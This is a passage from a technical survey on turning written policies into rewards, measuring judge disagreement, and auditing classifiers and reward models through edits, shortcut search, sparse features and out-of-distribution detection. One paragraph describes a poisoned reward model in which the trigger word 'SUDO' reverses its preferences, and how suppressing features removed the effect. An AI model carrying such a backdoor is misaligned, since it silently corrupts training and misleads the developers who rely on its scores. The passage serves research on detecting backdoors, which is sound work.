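A better test keeps a whole policy out of training. When a model is trained and tested under the same policy, as in most earlier benchmarks, the results cannot show whether it is reading the policy or relying on familiarity with its categories. For classifiers of harmful images, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes training a model on one of five policies, whose categories differ in number and detail, and testing it on policies it has not seen. *PolicyMem* (2026) includes a comparable test for text with a held-out taxonomy.

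Developers can run a small version of this test by writing a policy that conflicts with common practice, such as one that permits advice about medicines and prohibits recipes, and having people label 200 messages under it. If the model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. A model that flags advice about medicines and permits recipes is using the categories from its training instead of the written policy.

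### From written rules to rewards

Developers also use written rules to train policies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. As He and colleagues describe it, training has two phases. In the first, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to randomly chosen principles, and developers train a new model on the revisions. In the second, the new model generates pairs of responses, and a judge model picks the response in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle. These choices provide the feedback for reinforcement learning.

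The second phase turns the constitution back into examples. The preference model, which serves as the reward model, learns only from the pairs that the judge compared. A score based on length may fit these comparisons, as it may fit human raters' choices, even though the constitution never mentions length. In that case, writing the criterion down has removed none of the ambiguity that the reward model has to resolve.

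Later methods still use the text when computing the reward. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into short propositions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or a judgemental remark. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true. The method then adds a weighted combination of these estimates to an ordinary reward model's score.

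Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. In the simplest version, a judge model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is

r = Σ w(i) × c(i) / Σ w(i)

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for clarity. If one judge decides that a response meets only the first two criteria, the response gets 8 out of 10, or 0.8. A second judge with a different standard of clarity might give the same response 1.0. Training will push the policy towards the standard of whichever judge the developer uses.

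The rubric settles some matters that comparisons leave open. A longer response earns no extra points unless it meets another criterion, and anyone reading the rubric can see that the ambulance criterion counts for more than clarity. But a rubric for chest pain has no criteria for a question about tax, so each new kind of prompt needs a new rubric. A person or another language model has to decide what matters for that kind of prompt before the judge can score any responses.

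### Different readings of the same text

He et al. measured how often models disagree about whether a response follows a rule. They took 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and reworded them as demands on a response. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a demand to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

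The rewording probably contributed to these figures. Applying the original principles means choosing the better of two responses, and there is usually some answer. The new versions require judging whether a single response meets a demand, even when the conversation has nothing to do with that demand. For example, it is hard to say whether a bread recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Disagreement about the original principles may therefore be less common.

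To measure the amount of disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With five judges and two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers tried to reduce disagreement between the judges in two ways. The first was to tell every judge to read the rule using the same strategy, chosen from twelve adapted from legal practice. A narrow strategy, for example, keeps to the literal words, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Without such an instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, although most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Sharing a strategy often reduced disagreement. Many strategies helped for some rules, but only a few helped for the rule about humanity's benefit.

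Hart anticipated a limit to this method when he pointed out in *The Concept of Law* that canons of interpretation are themselves general rules whose words need interpreting. He et al. argue that restricting the allowed strategies can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged. This is true if every judge applies one strategy in the same way, but not in general. If ten of twelve readings approve a response and two reject it, the entropy is 0.65 bits. Keeping just one reading from each side raises it to 1 bit.

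The second method was to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged responses under all twelve strategies. The program favoured wordings on which the twelve readings agreed. These are three of the five results, measured on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting:

| Original demand | Entropy | Revised demand | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
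| "discourage and oppose torture" | 0.265 | "not promote or condone torture" | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" | 0.345 | "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" | 0.033 |

The average would be 0.413 if one reading in twelve dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if this happened in only about 8% of conversations.

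The first row shows how the improvement came about. A bread recipe does not oppose torture, so under the original rule a literal reader would reject it, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would accept it. Both would accept it under the revised rule. But the revised rule may also allow a neutral answer to a question about torture, whereas the original required opposition. He et al. acknowledge that the meaning shifted, although their discussion gives the two wordings in the opposite order from their list of results.

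Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions found no substantial shift in meaning. But He and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended. A rule that every response satisfies, for example, would produce perfect agreement and be worthless. One of their two rewriting methods therefore penalises changes to the text, but it counts changed characters, so adding "not" incurs only a small penalty. The near-zero entropies come from a single model under twelve instructions, so other models, or people, might still disagree about the new wording.

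People disagree about written criteria too, and a rating form can hide the disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study the common practice of checking a judge model against human ratings. The check assumes that each item has one correct rating, but whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural context, and a rater may think that both answers are reasonable. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy.

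Suppose 30% of raters consider a remark toxic, 20% consider it harmless and 50% find either answer reasonable. The rating form asks whether the remark is toxic and allows only "yes" or "no". If raters in the last group choose "yes" one time in ten, the total for "yes" is 35%. If they choose it nine times in ten, the total is 75%. The majority label changes although nobody's view of the remark has changed. A judge model whose judgments match the raters' views, but which chooses differently when either answer is reasonable, will appear to disagree with them.

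Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual check performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They propose first changing the rating form so that raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, or choose "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" would do. For the message about stage fright, a large share of "maybe" answers would be a reason for the developer to amend clause 3, while an even split between "yes" and "no" could also come from careless raters.

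Disagreement between models can help find such clauses. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and collected responses from twelve leading models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones.

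Someone writing a specification can start with the cases on which models disagree, but the association does not show that unclear wording caused all the violations, since difficult dilemmas could produce both disagreement and mistakes. As with the rival classifiers trained on cow and camel pictures, the method cannot find cases on which every model makes the same mistake.

Agreement between models also does not show that the policy text determined the result. Five models may all flag the eczema message because they learned the same idea of medical advice in training, and they might do so without the policy. An auditor can test this by running the models with and without it. If they agree only when given the policy, the text produced the agreement. In the medical example, the text specifies that a recommendation must concern a particular person and that all three clauses must hold, but not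 what counts as an illness. Each reader has to fill that in, and a language model does so with concepts it acquired in training.

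## Reading the criterion out of a trained model

A written policy leaves part of the criterion to the model that applies it, so an auditor has to examine the model itself to learn which rule it follows. The auditor can edit inputs, search automatically for shortcuts, inspect the model's internal features, or restate its choices as principles or named concepts. Each method produces a candidate rule, which describes the model only if it predicts the model's labels on both familiar and novel inputs.

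### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone, so the change in output measures how much the model relies on that feature. In the linear cow–camel classifier with weights of (1, 2), moving a cow from grass to sand lowers the logit by 8. Replacing the cow with a camel and keeping the grass lowers it by only 2, so the ground affects the logit four times as much as the animal does.

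Probabilities show this less clearly, because they barely move when a classifier is nearly certain. Swapping the animal lowers the probability of "cow" by 4 percentage points. With weights of (2, 4), which express the same rule, the same swap would lower it by a quarter of a point.

These two edits to one picture of a cow on grass are enough to distinguish the four rules from the first example, because each rule gives a different pair of labels. Under the "either" rule, neither edit changes the label, so an auditor who changes one feature at a time could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Changing both together would change the label, which would show that either feature alone is enough to produce it.

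Edits to real photographs also change more than intended. A cow pasted onto a beach may have a sharp outline or the wrong shadow. As a control, the auditor can paste the same cow onto a different meadow. If that lowers the logit by 1 and the beach lowers it by 8, roughly 7 of the 8 come from replacing meadow with beach.

### The classifier that detected chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The well-known story of a pneumothorax classifier that detected chest drains comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined an existing network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes,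 noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had one.

The network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with a pneumothorax above a random scan without one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

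Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared groups of patients and did not edit any scans. Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, such as the amount of trapped air. Erasing the drain from some scans and adding one to others would measure its effect directly. The comparison shows that the network is unsafe for finding untreated cases, but it is weaker evidence of the rule the network follows.

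The same researchers also tried to find the subgroup automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax scans by the network's own features and compared the group with the most errors to the group with the fewest. Drains appeared in 17% of the first and 84% of the second, so a person looking through the two groups would probably notice the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the method barely separated out the scans with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

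*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies one reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, so clustering its features may not reveal a difference in how the images were acquired, even when that difference causes errors. Splitting the test set by hospital records won't reveal the difference either if nobody recorded it.

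Designers may be able to reduce the problem once they know about it. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a later pneumothorax classifier that also detects chest tubes and examines small patches of the lung. They report comparable performance with and without tubes.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

The radiologist had to notice the drains before anyone could test them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should be irrelevant to the task, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the code can check the whole training sample without calling GPT-4o again.

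They applied the method to natural-language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 training examples. The program removed duplicates, repaired faulty code, and kept the patterns that were associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. It then selected ten of the remaining patterns.

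The next stage edits the text to test whether the classifier uses the pattern, since an association in the data does not show that it does. For example, if the premise is "The shop opened at nine", changing the hypothesis from "The shop did not open until noon" to "The shop stayed shut until noon" removes the negation word and preserves the contradiction. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the new pair without being given the intended label. A pattern counts as verified if such edits lower the probability that the classifier assigns to the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

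These are five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop after removal | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
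| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "Is" or a similar word in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or a similar word in the premise, "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Nine patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. Both models learned from the same labels, so the labels alone did not determine which shortcuts each one picked up.

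Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data need not influence the model. This evidence is weak because they had only 27 edited pairs, the estimated drop was about as large as for some verified patterns, and they calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is still unclear whether the classifiers use this pattern.

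Verifying a pattern also does not show that it is illegitimate. In a classifier of toxic comments, removing words like "idiot" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, and removing religious keywords lowered it by about 43. Most people would object to a classifier that treats a mention of Islam as a sign of toxicity, but insults are arguably part of what "toxic" means, so someone has to decide which patterns belong to the intended criterion. The figures are upper limits, because the program often removed several patterns at once.

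The researchers ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, without any reward model to edit against, so the results describe the collection itself. In one part, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.39. In the mathematics part, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 22.7. The largest ratio, 161, was for refusals of requests for personal information, which may simply be the correct response. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. The data there may contain no shortcut, or may contain one that a line of code cannot express, such as a topic or a writing style.

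### Features inside reward models

Shortcuts that no one can write as code may still be visible inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, so that each is easier to interpret. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses these features to study reward models that reverse their preference when the wording changes but the substance does not.

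The researchers began with pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly, and altered them until the ranking flipped. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response that it might be harmful, and a sentence to the worse one saying that it was helpful and safe. They also tested a poisoned reward model, in which the word "SUDO" at the end of a prompt reversed the preference.

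They then trained a small classifier to separate the altered pairs from the originals. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model and paraphrased conversations about harmful topics, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time when given the raw activations and 94.6% when given the sparse features. The autoencoder computes its features from the same activations, so it adds no information, but it makes the difference much easier to find. However, the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting rather than the cause of the flip. Paraphrases that leave the ranking unchanged would help to show which it learned.

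Suppressing features tests more directly whether they matter. Suppressing those that the trigger word activated most raised the poisoned model's accuracy on the affected pairs from 0% to 95.1%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, suppressing the features that paraphrasing activated most corrected only 29.5% of pairs and lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 100% to 85.8%. A few features thus account for nearly all of the trigger's effect, but for much less of the effect of paraphrasing.

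Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure sensitivity to surface changes while a reward model is still in training. Simple rules strip formatting, padding or stock phrases from the preferred response, and the rejected response stays as it was. If m is the preferred response's lead in score before the edit and m′ its lead afterwards, then

sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that make m′ negative)

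weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. Suppose a lead of 2.0 shrinks to 1.7 when the bullet points go. The sensitivity is 0.3, and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7 in training. If the lead shrinks to 0.6, the sensitivity is 1.4 and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality. Guessing at random between two responses would also give 50%, so the method seems to have removed a misleading preference without teaching the model to recognise the better response. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

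The timing of the measurement also mattered. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A model's reliance on a cue develops during training, so an audit of an early version may not apply to the finished one.

### Principles and named concepts

An auditor may want a short statement of what a model prefers instead of a list of cues. The rubrics discussed earlier state the criterion before training, whereas *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers principles from choices already made. A language model sees pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies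 each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the program keeps those that most often match the original choices.

To test the extracted principles, another copy of the language model receives them in its prompt and chooses between unseen pairs. This test shows little on ordinary human preferences, because the model agrees with people about as often without the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. With principles extracted from 324 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices in another 324 pairs, compared with 34% without principles. The principles had captured something about the reversed preferences, but left 39% of the choices unexplained. In a smaller experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with principles that GPT-4o had used successfully, so the meaning of a principle depends partly on which model reads it.

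The principles summarise a dataset, but a reward model trained on it may follow a different rule that fits the same choices. To describe the reward model, an auditor should have it rank the pairs and extract principles from those rankings. The unseen pairs came from the same dataset as the others, so the 61% is weak evidence about unfamiliar responses.

A concept-bottleneck model is designed so that people can read its criterion. It scores named concepts, such as "hump" and "grass", then computes the label from those scores alone, so anyone can see whether "grass" has a large weight. The names can mislead, though, because the model learns each concept from examples. If every hump in the training pictures appeared above sand, the "hump" score may respond to sand.

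Researchers can also explain a trained model in terms of named concepts. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, found that these explanations changed for the same model depending on which pictures and concepts were used to produce them. They prove that, in a simple linear case with only one relevant concept, the usual method's chance of ranking that concept first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added. They propose giving each concept's importance an uncertainty estimate, which should be large when the pictures contain no example of the concept.

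### Predicting labels on novel inputs

The cow–camel classifier shows how an explanation can match a model perfectly on familiar data and still be wrong. Suppose an auditor knows only its logits for the training pictures, and fits weights for shape and ground to them. Each of these explanations reproduces the logits exactly:

| Weights for shape and ground | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand |
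|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the real classifier) | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 and 1 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

According to the last explanation, the classifier uses only the animal to classify a picture. More training pictures would not expose the mistake, because they would fit more than one explanation, just as they fit more than one rule for the classifier.

*Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (2021) summarised models as sets of up to 20 rules and tested the rules on data altered in three ways. The rules still predicted the model's answers for some datasets, but for others they had captured patterns in the data that the model did not use.

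*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) judges interpretations mainly by whether they predict a model's behaviour on novel inputs. The study trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also checks that the brackets are properly nested. The string ")(" separates the rules, since its counts match but its nesting is wrong. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like ")(", most fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

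The researchers then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each position in its input. Some heads singled out the positions at which more brackets had closed than opened. Models in which a head did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to novel ones. A similar sign predicted the behaviour of 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

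In many bracket models, disabling the attention pattern of a head that predicted the nesting rule made the answers follow the rule more closely, so the head had been interfering with it. Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had large effects on novel strings. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data, much as the "either" rule hides the effect of a single edit, but become unreliable elsewhere.

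A few models accepted any novel string that began with an opening bracket. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have been right only 75% of the time, so a perfectly accurate description of their behaviour on those strings would have left it out. The researchers think these models learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for the kinds of string they were trained on.

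These results come from small models, artificial tasks and rules that the researchers knew in advance. They also depended on comparing many trained models, which an auditor of a single large model does not have. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

UNMASK's results on natural-language inference allow a rough test with ordinary language models. Its edits confirmed that both BERT and RoBERTa use word overlap as a sign of entailment, and the test statistics were similar for both models. UNMASK also tested them on HANS, a dataset that includes pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that relied only on overlap would label every such pair an entailment. BERT did so for about 90% of the pairs with rearranged words, but RoBERTa for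 only about 20%. The edits correctly identified a cue that both models use, but did not show how far it would override other evidence on unfamiliar sentences.

An auditor should therefore write down what the extracted rule predicts for novel inputs before running the model on them, and score those predictions separately. Suppose a test set has 980 ordinary pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, plus ten of cows on sand and ten of camels on grass. If a classifier uses only the ground, the rule "it classifies by the animal" would still predict its answers on 98% of the pictures, but on none of the 20 unusual ones. This check needs no human labels, because it compares the rule's predictions with the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

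## Flagging novel inputs and deciding when not to answer

An audit before deployment covers only the inputs that someone collected or thought of. Once a classifier is in use, its operator has to decide for each new input whether to accept the classifier's answer or withhold it and perhaps ask a person. To decide, many systems compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which estimates how novel the input is, and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold.

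Novelty is only a rough guide to whether an answer needs checking. A system that withholds answers on novel inputs would needlessly withhold one for the cow on grass in heavy rain, which is novel but has a clear label. It would also answer for the half-baked bagel, which may look familiar and still have no definite label.

### Four scores for novelty

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier assigns to its most likely category. A low MSP counts as a sign of novelty. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the score as a baseline in 2016.

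In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score, which depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. With the sign chosen so that a high score means a familiar input, the formula is

energy score = ln(sum of exp(logit) over all categories)

Logits of 10 and 8 give the same MSP as logits of 2 and 0 (0.88), but the energy score is 10.13 for the first pair and 2.13 for the second.

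Kimin Lee and colleagues used the network's features instead in 2018. They calculated the average features μ(k) of each training category and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a category and how they vary together. The score of an input with features z is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest category:

distance² = smallest value, over all k, of (z − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(k))

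With a single feature, this is the squared gap divided by the variance. A gap of 2 gives 4 if the variance is 1, and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

The fourth score is the likelihood p(x) under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. An input with a low likelihood counts as novel. From 2018 on, several groups reported that such models can give out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, though the approach had previously looked like the most principled one.

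The cow–camel classifier shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose the shape and ground features of ordinary pictures are each normally distributed around their usual values with a variance of 0.5. The weights are still (1, 2), and the logits are half the earlier value for "cow" and minus half of it for "camel". The generative model matches the distribution of the training pictures exactly. The last row gives the threshold at which each score accepts 95% of ordinary pictures.

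| Picture | MSP | Energy score | Squared distance | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cow on grass | 0.993 | 2.51 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Cow on sand | 0.953 | 1.55 | 8 | −5.8 |
| Aeroplane over grass | 0.982 | 2.02 | 2 | −2.8 |
| Cow in front of a plain wall | 0.731 | 0.81 | 8 | −5.8 |
| Accepted if | at least 0.917 | at least 1.29 | at most 6.0 | at least −4.8 |

All four scores accept the aeroplane, the only picture here with no correct label, and flag the cow in front of the wall, which anyone could label. MSP and energy accept the cow on sand because the sand produces a confident answer, while the other two scores flag it because no training picture combined those features.

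### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that failures like these have no simple fix, because the usual scores measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance in feature space measures whether the input's features are unusual, while MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to assign. An input from a different distribution can have ordinary features and a confident label, and a familiar input can have neither.

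In one demonstration, a network learned to classify small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and was then used to detect dogs as novel inputs. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that it ranked a random dog as more novel than a random familiar picture only about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell them apart. A second network, trained to separate cars from trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

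To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of ID and OOD images labelled as such. A real detector never has those labels, so the oracle's remaining error indicates how much of the difference is missing from the features. For a large DINOv2 model, pretrained on images from across the internet, that error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand categories. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the features better.

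Even features that contain the difference can be hard to use. When the researchers used OOD data to select the most informative directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. So a designer who doesn't know what kinds of OOD input the model will receive can't make this selection in advance.

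Li and colleagues tested scores based on logits across 14 ImageNet models and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. They report the FPR@95, which is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It averaged 66.5% for maximum softmax probability (MSP) and over 60% for energy and two similar scores, so on average these detectors missed most of the novel images.

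One cause is that familiar images can have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each be the label, so the classifier divides its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Conversely, the classifier can be confident about novel images. It labelled pictures of striped textures as confidently as ordinary ImageNet photographs, although "striped" is not an ImageNet category, and every logit score did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

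The results for text were similar. BART, a language model, was fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another and was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR@95 was at least 95% for all four scores. This example is weaker than the others because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. A classifier that handles the new sentences correctly ought to be confident about them, so failing to flag them may do no harm.

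Designers often choose architectures and training methods to make a classifier ignore a change of camera or hospital. Li and colleagues recognise that the better this works, the harder it is to detect the change from the classifier's output. Someone who wants the classifier to ignore the change but still wants to know about it has to detect it with a separate model.

### Remedies that depend on knowing what will turn up

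Outlier exposure adds a set of outliers, images from other categories, to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them:

loss = error on the labelled ID images + α × error on the outliers

The training target for each outlier is an equal probability for every known category. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, with α = 0.5. It detected most new categories better than an ordinary network, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also became worse at its main task, with accuracy more than 10% lower on altered pictures of known categories, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Training the network to be unsure about many unfamiliar pictures evidently also made it unsure about some pictures whose labels are clear.

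A designer can instead add an "unseen" class for inputs that fit none of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like anything in the unseen class. An extra class works when the designer can collect representative examples of what the network will encounter. This is possible in a factory with five known kinds of debris on its conveyor belt, but not for a self-driving car, which encounters something different each time.

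Ensembles are popular because they separate two kinds of uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members

If two members both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cow, the total is 0.69 and all of it comes from the first term. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the total is again 0.69, but 0.49 of it is disagreement. Many researchers have used the disagreement term as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the ID training set grows, because more data determine the model's parameters more exactly, while the number of OOD inputs in the world stays the same. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a classifier that estimated the uncertainty in its last layer became worse at detecting OOD images as its training set grew, ending up little better than an ordinary one.

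The objection holds for novelty, but disagreement between diverse models is still a sign that training did not settle the label. If some models followed the animal rule and others the ground rule, they would still disagree about the cow on sand no matter how many more pictures of the same two kinds they were trained on, but they would agree about the cow in the rain.

Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together helped on textures but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. Larger models with broader pretraining did better, but the best score always stayed below the oracle. Some of this improvement came from models whose pretraining had included the supposedly novel pictures. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and detection improved sharply for models pretrained on that collection.

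Generative models do not depend on labels, but a low likelihood is also different from novelty. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs are numbers from one with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID numbers gives −3 and 3 the same low likelihood. Yet 3 is about 55 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the ID one. Telling the two kinds of input apart depends on the ratio between the two densities, and a model of familiar data supplies only one of them. A wrong model with its mean far below zero would detect the OOD numbers better than the correct one, because the likelihood it assigns falls as numbers rise above that mean.

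A generative model can also be accurate at the wrong level of detail. If half the training pictures show a thousand breeds of dog and half show ten breeds of cat, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would score any dog as more novel than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to flag aeroplanes as novel.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

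Later work mostly supports Li and colleagues, but it also shows how much the figures depend on the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested detectors on documents, text and images in 19 settings. A classifier given OOD labels separated novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The title overstates the result, at least for scanned documents. When Balachandran removed one kind of document at a time from training, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance detected the removed kind with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifier with labels.

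The same preprint describes how a detector can look far worse than it is when the supposedly novel category was in the training data. One test treated memos as OOD although the model had trained on them, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the training data for the "novel" category.

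*MOOD* (2026) examines models that predict the properties of materials and finds both of the failures that Li and colleagues describe. In two of its five tasks, a classifier with OOD labels reached an AUROC of about 0.60, while 15 detectors without them averaged about 0.52. In other cases, even the classifier with labels found nothing, so no better detector could have helped. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers an explanation for such missing information. It claims to prove that training on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, removes all domain information from the features. The proof describes an ideal case, and Li and colleagues' oracles show that real networks often retain some of this information.

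For images, the hardest recent test comes from the mistakes in ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and left 2,597 of them without a category. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, had annotators examine each of these with the help of image searches and a language model's description:

| Verdict | Photographs | Share |
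|---|---|---|
| Shows a definite thing outside the thousand categories | 655 | 25% |
| Shows a known category after all | 962 | 37% |
| Ambiguous | 980 | 38% |

Only a quarter of the photographs that people had failed to categorise were certainly novel. A larger share were ambiguous, and a better novelty detector would not determine how to label them.

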